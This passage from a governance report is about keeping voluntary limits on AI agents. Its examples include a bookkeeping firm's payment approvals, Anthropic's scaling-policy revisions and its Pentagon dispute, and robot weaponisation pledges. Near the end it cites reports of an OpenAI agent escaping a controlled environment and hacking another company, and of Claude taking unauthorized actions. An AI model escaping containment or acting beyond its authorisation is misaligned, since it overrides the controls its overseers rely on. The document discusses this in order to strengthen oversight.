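A group of small deployers could set up its own scheme, though. The strongest reason to do so is that checking costs each firm less when they share it. An outside check with back-checks costs the bookkeeping firm about $2,400 a year. If twenty firms instead paid a checker to make unannounced visits to five of them each year, chosen at random, the total would be $12,000, or $600 per firm.

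Each member would then have a 25 percent chance of a visit in any year. A firm that had dropped approvals would fail any visit and lose 200,000 dollars of business, so its expected loss would be 50,000 dollars a year, well above the 30,000 it saves. It would still have a 42 percent chance (0.75^3) of going three years without a visit, so three clean years wouldn't prove to a client that a firm had kept its approvals.

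The calculation works only if clients learn which firm failed. If the scheme lets a cheat resign quietly, the cheat loses at most $1,900 worth of shared reputation, and the inspections achieve nothing. The scheme should publish the name of every firm that leaves, with the reason. Somebody outside the industry, such as a retired judge or a panel of clients, should decide whether to expel a firm, because competitors could abuse that power and antitrust law may not let them have it. The scheme also shouldn't lose money when it expels a member, so firms should pay a year's fees in advance and forfeit them if they have to leave.

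| Scheme | Who checks a member | Who learns the result | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, before 2002 | The company itself | The association | Offers of help and pressure from other members |
| Nuclear institute | The association | The association, and twice the regulator | An inspection, and in one case a shutdown |
| White House accord, 2026 | An internal team and an outside auditor | The company's directors | No announced penalty |
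| Bookkeeping scheme (invented) | A shared checker, on unannounced visits | The client shops | Expulsion, with the firm's name published |

Twenty firms will find it hard to agree on one limit. Some will want a threshold of 2,000 dollars because they have larger clients, and a few may want an exception for urgent payments. If the common rule is looser than the bookkeeping firm's 500-dollar limit, the firm can join and still keep its own promise, as long as it asks the shared checker to test both. Its clients then get the cheaper inspections without a weaker limit, and the firm's promise stays in force if the scheme collapses.

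If the only available scheme has no inspections and has never expelled anyone, the firm is probably better off alone. Joining would group it with firms that may have stopped reading invoices, and its clients could not tell them apart. It could spend the membership fee on a checker instead.

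## Keeping the limit under pressure

If a bookkeeping firm can limit its AI agent without needing anyone else's agreement, it can remove the limit the same way. Checkers and refunds help clients catch a firm that secretly breaks its promise, but they do little about one that openly withdraws it. In the last week of February 2026, Anthropic withdrew one of two promises that had become hard to keep and kept the other.

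### The pause that Anthropic took back

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The policy set capability thresholds, such as being able to help somebody make a biological weapon, and required stricter safeguards once a model reached them. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to build or release any model that could cause a catastrophe without measures that kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company was supposed to pause.

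This promise limited which models Anthropic could build and release, not how autonomously a finished model could act. But it was unilateral and could have become extremely expensive to keep, so it shows how such promises end.

On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) removed the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund compare the old and new terms in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance.

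| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause development and release | No general commitment to pause |
| Safeguards already in place | Keep them | Keep them, whatever competitors do |
| Protecting model weights from hostile governments | A commitment at higher capability levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Future safety work | Safeguards set for two levels ahead, some barely defined | Public goals that the company grades itself on |
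| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. The company also pointed to slow government action on safety, and to safeguards that no company could build alone. The research organisation RAND had said in a report that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible".

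The main reason, though, was competition. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced the company to pause. The same problem applies to any limit a company triggers by its own judgement. A bookkeeping firm would face it if it promised to restore approvals whenever it judged its agent unreliable.

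### Whether it was a broken promise

Critics complained that Anthropic had made the pause look more binding than it was. A footnote had always contained an escape clause, which in 2023 covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, widened the clause to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund conclude that the commitments were conditional in principle, but that many people took the pause as binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

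Anthropic doesn't seem to have broken the promise in the narrow sense of training a model while the policy required a pause. According to the new policy, a race in which one careful company stops and others don't "has not yet arisen". But people who valued the promise to pause were relying on it for exactly that situation, and Anthropic withdrew it beforehand.

Anthropic changed another clause closer to the point when it might have applied. The old policy required a written case explaining how the company had dealt with the risks once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross this threshold, but that this was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement to write the case. The company did still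 explain itself in another form, having meanwhile published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

The loss goes beyond Anthropic's own conduct. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger because the company would have given up so much, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable while justifying a release would not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

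### Later versions, and a pause without a promise

Anthropic amended the policy four more times in under five months, tightening it in some ways and loosening it in others. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) narrowed the group entitled to read the full reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

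Version 3.4 also changed the threshold for AI that automates AI research. Crossing that threshold can trigger a compulsory outside review. One way to cross it is for AI to help double the pace of progress. If AI tools made research twice as fast while other causes slowed it by half, leaving overall progress level, the company would not count this as doubling under version 3.4. The company sensibly explains that the threshold should capture runaway acceleration, but someone who had read only an earlier version might have expected this case to count.

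Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but later paused some work anyway. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI tightened its safety practices, while Anthropic said its most capable models needed no pause if it followed its own safeguards. Soon after, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that both companies were pausing or slowing some training and releases, though neither was stopping.

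On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still rejects halting AI development altogether, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

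After withdrawing the promise, Anthropic might still pause, but outsiders had no grounds for expecting a pause until the company announced one.

Anthropic also made a new promise that for 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. This is easier to test than a promise of "acceptable" risk because it specifies a period and an action, although the company decides which models count and calls the rule an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) notes that Amodei had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026) calls two weeks hopelessly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. That may be true, but outsiders learn more about a company's reliability from a short wait it observes than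 from a long one it later drops.

### The contract terms that Anthropic kept

The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. Anthropic had loosened some of its usual terms for national security work, but it still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Only the weapons term limits autonomy, since the surveillance term restricts what people may use the model for whether or not a person is in control.

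In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the appeals court's opinion closely, reports that Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the day of the new scaling policy, and gave the company three days to agree, but Anthropic refused.

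| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses to remove the two prohibitions |
| 27 February | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using its products; OpenAI announces its own Pentagon deal |
| 3 March | Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| 26 March | A federal judge in California temporarily blocks the penalties |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington declines to suspend a designation under a second law |
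| 27 August | The California judge strikes down the first designation |
| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the second, by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

A supply-chain designation is normally meant for suppliers that might tamper with their products. This one barred Claude from the department's systems and from contractors' work for the department. *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Liang, 2026) reports that Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. In a memorandum, an official argued that the company might make its software stop working. The official also raised an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no switch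 for turning the software off remotely.

The California case depended on the government's motives. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the record behind the government's actions "slim". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reports that Lin found the penalties unconstitutional, partly because the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which was inconsistent with suspecting the company of sabotage.

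The Washington court applied a different law, passed in 2018, with a broader definition of risk. When it declined to suspend the designation in April, it weighed the military's needs against "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports. In September its majority held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". The majority found that Anthropic met the definition by shaping how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, however good its intentions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

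The department's supporters have a serious argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. That objection would justify finding another supplier, but it is harder to see why it would justify Trump's order to every federal agency, which Lin blocked.

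The Washington case was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026) in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to rehear it. Anthropic therefore began December with one designation struck down, the other in force, and its two prohibitions unchanged.

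The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic would not sign away the limit. It doesn't show that nobody used Claude in a forbidden way, which outsiders can't check in classified systems. It also doesn't show that the weapons limit is permanent. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's view that AI is not *yet* reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that reason could stop applying as models improve.

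### Why Anthropic kept one promise and dropped the other

One promise was worded more clearly than the other. "Lethal autonomous warfare" is easier to recognise than a risk above "acceptable levels", though people could still argue about how much human control stops a weapon from counting as autonomous. This difference explains less than it seems to, because a vague promise is usually easier to keep on paper. Anthropic could have kept its pause commitment by continuing to find its risks acceptable.

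How much the company stood to lose may be a better explanation. A pause would have stopped its main work and affected every employee and investor, while refusing the Pentagon put one contract at risk, at least at first. Later events fit this explanation less well, because Anthropic says that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, and it still hasn't given way. It may also have gained something from refusing. Liang notes that Claude overtook ChatGPT in app downloads for the first time after the Pentagon's decision, so the net cost is unknown.

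Competitors' conduct can't fully explain why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause but kept its limit on weapons, since a competitor was ready to take advantage of both. Anthropic defended dropping the pause by arguing that restraint by one company lets less careful ones take over. It could have argued the same about weapons, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move against Anthropic. But the competitive damage was different, because a developer can lose a customer and still compete, whereas it might not be able to after a long pause.

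The two promises also took different legal forms. Anthropic's board could rewrite the scaling policy on its own. The prohibitions were in a contract, and the Pentagon needed Anthropic's signature to remove them, so the company could keep them by declining to sign. This is one reason to put limits in client contracts, although the company and the client can still remove a limit quickly if both want to.

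Finally, giving way to Hegseth would have been a very public surrender, with a deadline that journalists could follow. Anthropic also announced its change to the scaling policy publicly, but in a long document full of technical levels, so far fewer people could tell what the company had removed.

Two cases aren't enough to decide between these explanations, because nearly all of them would lead us to expect the same promise to survive. The promise that survived was clearer, less burdensome at first, written into a contract and more visible. The pressures also differed, since the Pentagon had made an actual demand, while the company had not yet been required to pause. A company that kept a burdensome promise it could have rewritten on its own would be a more informative case, as would one that publicly gave up a clear contractual limit.

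### Two environmental promises that ended in the open

Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium had better monitoring than almost any other voluntary promise. In 2006 the main soy traders agreed not to buy soy grown on Amazon land cleared after July of that year, a cutoff they later changed to July 2008. Satellite images showed where soy had replaced forest, so the traders could refuse to buy from those farms.

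The moratorium on Amazon soy seems to have worked. In *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (2015), Gibbs and colleagues found that almost 30 percent of new soy planting in the Amazon replaced forest in the two years before the agreement, compared with about 1 percent by 2014. Some of that planting could have moved to old pasture while ranchers cleared forest instead. But in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (2020), Heilmayr and colleagues estimated that the agreement prevented about 18,000 square kilometres of deforestation over a decade. The margin of error was 9,000 either way, so the agreement probably did reduce deforestation, though by an uncertain amount.

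The agreement came under pressure because it was stricter than the law. Brazilian law generally lets owners of Amazon forest clear up to a fifth of it, but the traders refused soy even from land that farmers had cleared legally. The state of Mato Grosso, the country's largest soy producer, passed a law withdrawing tax benefits from companies in agreements that go beyond legal requirements. Brazil's competition authority investigated the traders as a possible cartel, and in August 2025 ordered them to suspend the moratorium, though later rulings delayed the order. The tax law took effect in January 2026, and that month Abiove, the association representing the largest traders, announced it was leaving.

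Like the Pentagon, Mato Grosso objected to companies refusing something that the law allowed, and penalised them for it. Satellites could detect soy planted where there had been forest, but this monitoring could not make it worthwhile for a trader to lose its tax benefits.

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance ended with less resistance. Banks began joining the UN-sponsored alliance in 2021, promising to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050. Republican politicians in the United States accused such groups of boycotting fossil fuel companies, possibly in breach of antitrust law. The six largest American banks left between December 2024 and January 2025. The remaining members loosened the alliance's temperature goal in April 2025, several large European banks left that summer, and in October those still in the alliance voted to stop operating as a membership body.

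The banks left openly, so better monitoring would not have helped. Monitoring raises the chance of catching a secret breach, but it doesn't deter a company from leaving openly unless the company also loses something by leaving. Many of the banks kept their own climate targets, but each could now revise them alone.

### Rules for changing a limit

A company can't prevent every kind of pressure, but it can decide in advance how its limit may change. Each rule in the table makes the bookkeeping firm's promise more reliable but also reduces the firm's freedom.

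| Rule | What clients gain | What the firm gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody outside the firm must agree to any loosening | The owner can't drop the limit alone in a bad year | A sensible change may fail or take months |
| 90 days' notice before loosening | Time to find another bookkeeper | Up to 7,400 dollars in delayed savings |
| Every past version stays online, with changes marked | They can spot a quiet rewording | Very little, apart from some embarrassment |
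| No conditions tied to competitors | The limit doesn't depend on facts they can't check | The freedom to match cheaper rivals |
| A fixed term that renews unless the firm gives notice | A definite period they can rely on | The freedom to loosen mid-term |
| A set procedure for leaving | The firm can't escape old breaches by quitting | A quick and cheap exit |

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Consultation is weaker than consent, because the board can hear an objection and still approve the change. But requiring consent can block every change, as it would if the bookkeeping firm needed a majority of its 200 clients to agree and only 60 ever answered their email. Requiring a majority of those who reply within a month would be more workable.

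Anthropic may publish a change as late as the day it takes effect, and it announced version 3.0 on its effective date, so nobody outside the company could respond before the old commitment ended. For the bookkeeping firm, which could save 30,000 dollars a year by dropping approvals, 90 days' notice would postpone about 7,500 dollars of savings, a modest price for giving clients time to leave. Notice should apply only to loosening the limit, so that the firm can still tighten it the same day if it discovers a new kind of fraud.

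Anthropic documents past versions well. Its website lists every version since 2023, and several have a marked-up copy showing each change. As of the page's May 2026 update, version 3.0 had no such copy, although it contained the biggest changes. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) also keeps the original wording of safety goals that the company has finished or altered. The company recorded one of them, on finding ways around its own safeguards, as complete in October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 target, and a reader can check that the goal didn't become easier.

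Old versions also show how a company reacts to its own failures. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed work. That is a good reason, but a company that simply found the deadline inconvenient would give the same one. When a company loosens a rule soon after breaking it, clients should look for evidence that the new rule works better.

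### Conditions, expiry and exit

Conditions tied to competitors are often less fair than they sound. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy still commits the company to delay development in two situations involving very powerful models. One is when it has a clear lead, and the other is when it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make a good case that their models are safe, and its own precautions fall short of theirs. Neither covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Amodei describes American developers as usually being in a close race, so the commitment doesn't apply where people would most want it. In other cases, the company would "strongly consider" pausing under the policy.

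Such conditions can also spread a failure from one company to the rest. Suppose five bookkeeping firms each promise to keep approvals as long as the other four do. If one drops them, the other four are free to do the same. If each promise instead depended on only half of the firms keeping the limit, the promises would survive one or two departures. The firms would still need public evidence of what each one does, because otherwise a firm could cite a rumour that a rival was lax whenever it wanted to cut costs.

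With an expiry date, clients know how long they can rely on a promise, but what happens on that date matters more. If the limit lapses automatically, the firm can abandon it by doing nothing, and clients may not notice. Automatic renewal is better for clients because the firm has to announce that it is ending the limit. This places little burden on an honest firm, although the firm can't loosen the limit during the term, which could hurt if, for example, both of its approvers resign before the term ends.

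An exit procedure should deal with the period before the exit as well as after it. The firm could commit to a last outside check covering every payment up to the final day, a last public report, and refunds for old breaches discovered within the following year. It could also let clients leave without a fee. These duties are partly meant to make quitting more expensive, but they shouldn't make it ruinous, or the firm will be tempted to keep the commitment in name only and stop reading invoices.

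The procedure also needs a rule for outside pressure. If a large customer demands an exemption, the company can promise to refuse that customer and keep the limit for everyone else, as Anthropic did. If a law or a court forbids the limit, the company can't promise to disobey, but it can promise to name the law and end only the part of the limit that the law forbids. Otherwise a company might present a commercial decision as a legal necessity. The soy traders had a real legal problem with the competition authority, but a company could choose to accept the loss of a tax benefit.

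### Why a revisable promise can be worth more

Absolute promises look stronger, and some promises are believable because they bind the company that makes them. One of Anthropic's board members described the new scaling policy as a move away from being tied "to the mast". But a promise binds a company only if people expect it to hold, so saying "never" adds little when everyone assumes the company will find a way out.

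Williams and Freund consider three options for Anthropic if its safeguards fell behind. It could pause and lose ground to its competitors. It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause, which would give it a reason to play down the risk its models added. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and offer more reporting instead. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely. They first reacted negatively to the third option but came to prefer it, because they think being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow.

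Suppose, for example, that one bookkeeping firm promises approvals forever. It can't loosen the promise without humiliation, so a client thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it will secretly stop within the year if approvals become a burden. Another firm promises approvals until December, with 90 days' notice of any change for next year. Because this firm can end its promise without humiliation, the client puts the chance that it will secretly stop at 10 percent. The second promise is better for a client signing a one-year contract, although it claims less. An insurer that needs ten years of protection might well disagree, since the second firm can honestly end its limit nine times before then.

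A strong objection to this argument is that a company can use it every time. A limit that the company revises whenever it becomes hard to keep protects people only when they don't need it, and being open about the revision doesn't restore the protection. Anthropic's defenders can point to the reports and goals it added in February, but the company mostly writes and grades these itself.

The bookkeeping firm can answer much of the objection by allowing changes to the limit only for the next term. Until 31 December 2027 the limit would be fixed, the owner could not amend it, and the firm would owe refunds for any breach. On 1 October the firm would have to announce any looser terms for 2028, along with its results so far and the savings it expects. A client who disliked the new terms would still have three months to move its accounts elsewhere while the approvals continued.

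## A small deployer's limit, worked through

Almost every company whose promises researchers have counted is much bigger than the bookkeeping firm. A 25-person firm that rents its AI from someone else is worse placed in some ways and better placed in others.

### What changes with size

Few people watch a small firm. The press ignored nearly all the large companies that missed their 2020 emissions targets, so it is very unlikely to investigate a bookkeeper.

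Checks also cost a small firm a larger share of its revenue, because the number of payments a checker must examine shrinks much more slowly than the firm does. The outside check described earlier costs about 2,400 dollars, which is 0.1 percent of the bookkeeping firm's annual revenue if it has 200 clients paying 1,000 dollars a month. For a two-person firm with ten such clients, the sample would only fall from 150 payments to about 120, and the check would cost roughly 1,900 dollars, or 1.6 percent of annual revenue.

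On the other hand, the bookkeeping firm does one simple thing, and every payment it makes appears on a statement the client already receives. A client can call the owner and ask how approvals work. The firm also writes its own client contracts, so it can put the limit in them without asking anyone else in its industry.

Sustainability schemes have dealt with small firms mostly by making promises easier to give. The SME Climate Hub offers small businesses a free international pledge to halve their emissions by 2030 and report their progress. The Science Based Targets initiative has let small companies pick a ready-made target instead of designing one. Fees for B Corp certification, which covers a company's overall social and environmental conduct, depend on revenue. These measures help honest firms with little money, but they also make promising easier for firms that don't mean it. There seems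 to be no count of how many small firms kept these promises to compare with the 61 percent for emissions targets.

So the starting estimate of six in ten could be too high or too low for the bookkeeping firm. The firm probably has nobody whose job is to make sure it keeps its promise, but its owner may sit a few desks from the clerk who approves the payments.

Some small firms will have a person approve every large payment and never mention it. A firm that dislikes publicity can put the limit in its contracts and leave it off its website, which gives competitors less to attack. But a shop still choosing a bookkeeper would not hear about the limit.

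### Clearpath's promise, and the sale of the company

Clearpath Robotics is a rare case of a small company that made a promise about autonomy and then had years to keep it. In August 2014 the Canadian robot maker had 56 employees, and its clients included the Canadian and American defence departments. *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots*, published by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, quotes Clearpath as having "vouched to not manufacture weaponized robots that remove humans from the loop". The campaign believed this declaration was the first of its kind by any company.

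Clearpath defined "killer robot" well, as a system in which "a human does not make the final decision" to take a potentially lethal action, so a gun that a soldier fires by remote control would not count. But the open letter announcing Clearpath's promise never explicitly states that the company won't build such weapons. In it, Clearpath calls them unethical, asks for an international ban, and says it will go on supplying autonomous systems to its military clients, "especially" for uses such as logistics, reconnaissance, and search and rescue.

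The company repeated its position when its founders signed a letter to the United Nations (Clearpath Robotics, 2017). A year later it signed a pledge that included the missing sentence. The 150 corporate signatories promised not to develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, or to support anyone else in doing so (World Economic Forum, *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots*, 2018).

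There seem to be no reports that Clearpath ever built one. That is encouraging, though outsiders can't inspect military contracts. The company kept its military clients and gave up what it called "potential future revenue", but it is unclear how much business it turned away. Because Clearpath only had to stay out of a market, its promise was easier to keep than a promise to go on paying clerks.

Rockwell Automation, a large American industrial company, completed its purchase of Clearpath in October 2023 (Rockwell Automation, 2023), for a reported 600 million dollars. Ryan Gariepy, the co-founder who drafted the 2014 letter, became Rockwell's vice-president of robotics. In an interview with Scott, published in *Q&A*, after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had begun, Gariepy supported "even weaponized robots, to some degree, for military purposes".

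This doesn't contradict the 2014 promise, which allowed armed robots as long as a person made the final decision. But the condition seems to have weakened. Gariepy now wants a human to be accountable "at some point", and an army could arguably satisfy that by naming an officer who answers for a weapon that picks its own targets. When Scott asked where to draw the line on lethal force, Gariepy talked about accountability, certification and testing. He did oppose using large language models for targeting decisions. He may not have been speaking for Rockwell, and the interview doesn't establish whether Rockwell considers itself bound by a promise that a much smaller company made nine years before the sale.

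The bookkeeping firm's limit is probably more at risk from a sale than from the owner changing their mind. An owner nearing retirement may sell to a chain with its own software and no interest in a 500-dollar threshold. The client contracts should therefore require any buyer to keep the limit for the rest of its term, and let clients leave without a fee if the firm is sold. The right to leave matters more, because clients can use it without going to court.

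### Six robot makers and a robot with a rifle

In October 2022 Clearpath signed a second promise with Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree. *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* (Crowe, 2022) reprints the text. The promise rules out arming a robot even if a person steers it, so it isn't strictly a limit on autonomy.

The six companies promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or support others in doing so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk. They said they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use for defence and law enforcement. Their letter named no one to check compliance and set no reporting date or penalty.

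Unitree already knew how hard this would be. Two months earlier, someone had exhibited what looked like its Go1 robot dog at a Russian arms fair with a rocket launcher on its back. The company told the South China Morning Post that its products were for civilians only. It could not trace the robot and blamed resellers.

Armed Unitree robots kept appearing after the pledge. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and security risks, lists several examples.

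| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | US Marines test a Unitree robot with a rocket launcher |
| May 2024 | Chinese state television shows Unitree robots in an exercise with Cambodia |
| April 2025 | A Chinese military video shows a Unitree Go2 firing an automatic rifle |
| July 2025 | A Chinese college shows two armed Unitree robots in a training exercise |

The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a group of American lawmakers that wants sanctions on Unitree, adds in a letter that a robot in the Cambodian exercise carried a rifle. Udinmwen (2026), in *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads*, reported that an armed version of another Unitree model appeared in joint military drills weeks before the company unveiled the model. If the timing is right, it is harder to blame an ordinary reseller.

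None of this proves that Unitree armed a robot or sold one to an army. The company says it doesn't sell to China's military, and Kharon found it unclear how the military got the robots. A political scientist whom Kharon interviewed pointed out that Unitree might break Chinese rules introduced in March 2025 by disclosing what it knows. Unitree's record looks worse on the customer reviews that the pledge asked for. At least eight of its university customers held licences for classified defence work. One of them, North University of China, stated in December 2022 that its purchase was for "weapon science and technology". That phrase may describe the department that paid rather than the purchase's purpose, because the lawmakers' letter cites a tender under a similar title that appears to name an academic discipline.

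In August 2024, nearly two years after the pledge, a Unitree marketing manager told Sky News (2024), "We can't control how buyers use the dog after they buy it." The company was still thinking about how to prohibit military use "in the future". Unitree had signed a pledge that depended on its customers' conduct, but it seems to have had no way to influence that conduct.

Price may explain part of this. *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026) gives a price of 1,600 dollars for the Go2, while Kharon gives 75,000 dollars for Spot, Boston Dynamics' robot dog. A seller can afford to ask a few questions before a 75,000-dollar sale. Spending an hour vetting each buyer of a 1,600-dollar robot would use up much of the profit, and resellers handle some of the sales anyway. "When possible" could therefore require almost nothing of one signatory even if it requires a good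 deal of another.

Unitree does not seem to have suffered in the market. It filed for a share offering in 2026, and Martina describes demand for the shares as frenzied. Kharon says the prospectus did not mention military applications. Scripps News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) reports that the United States banned imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots in July 2026. But the ban covers foreign makers regardless of whether they signed or kept the pledge, so it gives them no reason to keep it.

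Boston Dynamics has stayed closer to the wording of the pledge. Jason Fiorillo, its chief legal officer, told Congress that American and allied forces use its robots against improvised bombs and to guard sites, which the pledge allows (*Testimony of Jason Fiorillo*, 2026). He also said that robots agile enough for difficult terrain "will eventually be useful in the battlefield". This prediction suggests that pressure on the pledge will come from military use, though it is not a plan to arm the robots.

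The company has also backed a law that would bind its competitors. The law firm Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026) explains that the Massachusetts bill would ban making, selling or using armed robots and would let injured people sue. The bill passed the state's House by 155 to 1. By June 2026 it was before a Senate committee, along with the Senate's own version, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* (2025). The House bill exempts federal defence work, so it would not stop a signatory from arming robots for the Pentagon. California's legislature passed a similar bill without opposition in 2024, but the governor vetoed it as too restrictive for the police.

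A robot maker like Unitree loses control of its product when it sells it. The bookkeeping firm never sells its agent and makes every payment itself, so it can promise much more than Unitree could. Its weak point is that it depends on software it buys, which someone else can change.

### When the supplier changes the software

Wang and colleagues recommend that a company's commitments fit its place in the AI supply chain. Some signatories of the White House commitments had promised to protect model weights although they mostly didn't develop models. A bookkeeping firm would make a similar mistake if it promised that its agent will never *try* to pay an invoice alone, because the agent's behaviour depends largely on the supplier. The firm can promise that such a payment won't go through.

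It also can't pass the responsibility to the AI developers. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that the accord six developers signed in September 2026 leaves businesses that use their tools responsible for their own oversight. The article cites a survey of more than 300 American executives, in-house lawyers and HR staff, in which just 45 percent of employers had procedures for vetting AI suppliers.

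How much an update can damage the limit depends on where the approval step is.

| Where the approval step is | What a supplier's update can do | Who else can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's written instructions | Bring in a model that follows them less reliably | Anybody who can edit the instructions |
| In a setting of the supplier's product | Reset it or change what it covers | The firm's administrator |
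| In the firm's own payment software | Nothing, unless the agent can also reach the bank directly | The firm |
| At the client's bank | Nothing | The client, if the bank requires its consent |

Instructions are the weakest place to put a limit. Business Standard describes an OpenAI agent that escaped a controlled environment in July 2026 and hacked another AI company. An agent that pays bakers and wholesalers is unlikely to do anything like that, but the incident is a good reason to keep the approver's bank code where the agent can't reach it. A security specialist quoted in the same article recommends limiting the damage from a wrong decision, for example by using several narrow agents instead of one with access to everything. The bookkeeping firm could let one program read invoices and another prepare payments, and let neither approve payments.

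A firm of 25 people will rarely persuade a large supplier to promise advance notice of every change. It can turn off automatic updates where the product allows this and tell clients within two working days of learning about a change that affects payments, but neither step helps with a change that nobody announces.

A weekly test would show whether the approval limit still works. Every Monday an employee has the agent try to move 501 dollars from the firm's own account to its savings account, and withholds approval. If the money moves, the firm has lost nothing and knows that something has changed. About 100 payments a week need approval, so if the approval step were in the supplier's product, roughly 100 could go through unapproved between tests. With a block at the clients' banks, those payments would still wait for approval. The test covers only the firm's own account, but any client can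 run the same test on its own account in a few minutes.

### The same limit at two budgets

The table shows two complete versions of the firm's limit. The prices and hours are assumptions, as is the free second-approver rule at clients' banks, so a firm should replace them with its own quotes. The approvals cost the same in both versions, about 30,000 dollars a year in clerks' time, so the table shows what the firm pays to let outsiders see that the approvals happen.

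| Part | Lean version | Cost a year | Fuller version | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment block | Each client's bank holds large and new payments for a named employee's code | $0 | The same | $0 |
| Approval records | The client gets an email at each approval, with the invoice attached | $120 | A client login, with a copy of the log stored outside the firm | $1,200 |
| Refund clause | A lawyer writes it once for $900, spread over three years | $300 | The same, plus $30,000 held by an escrow agent | $2,300 |
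| Checker | Another bookkeeping firm examines 50 payments | $0 | An accountant whom the clients choose examines 150, and a second one rechecks 30 | $2,400 |
| False invoices | Ten clients a year send one each, for a $25 credit | $250 | The accountant plants ten a quarter | $640 |
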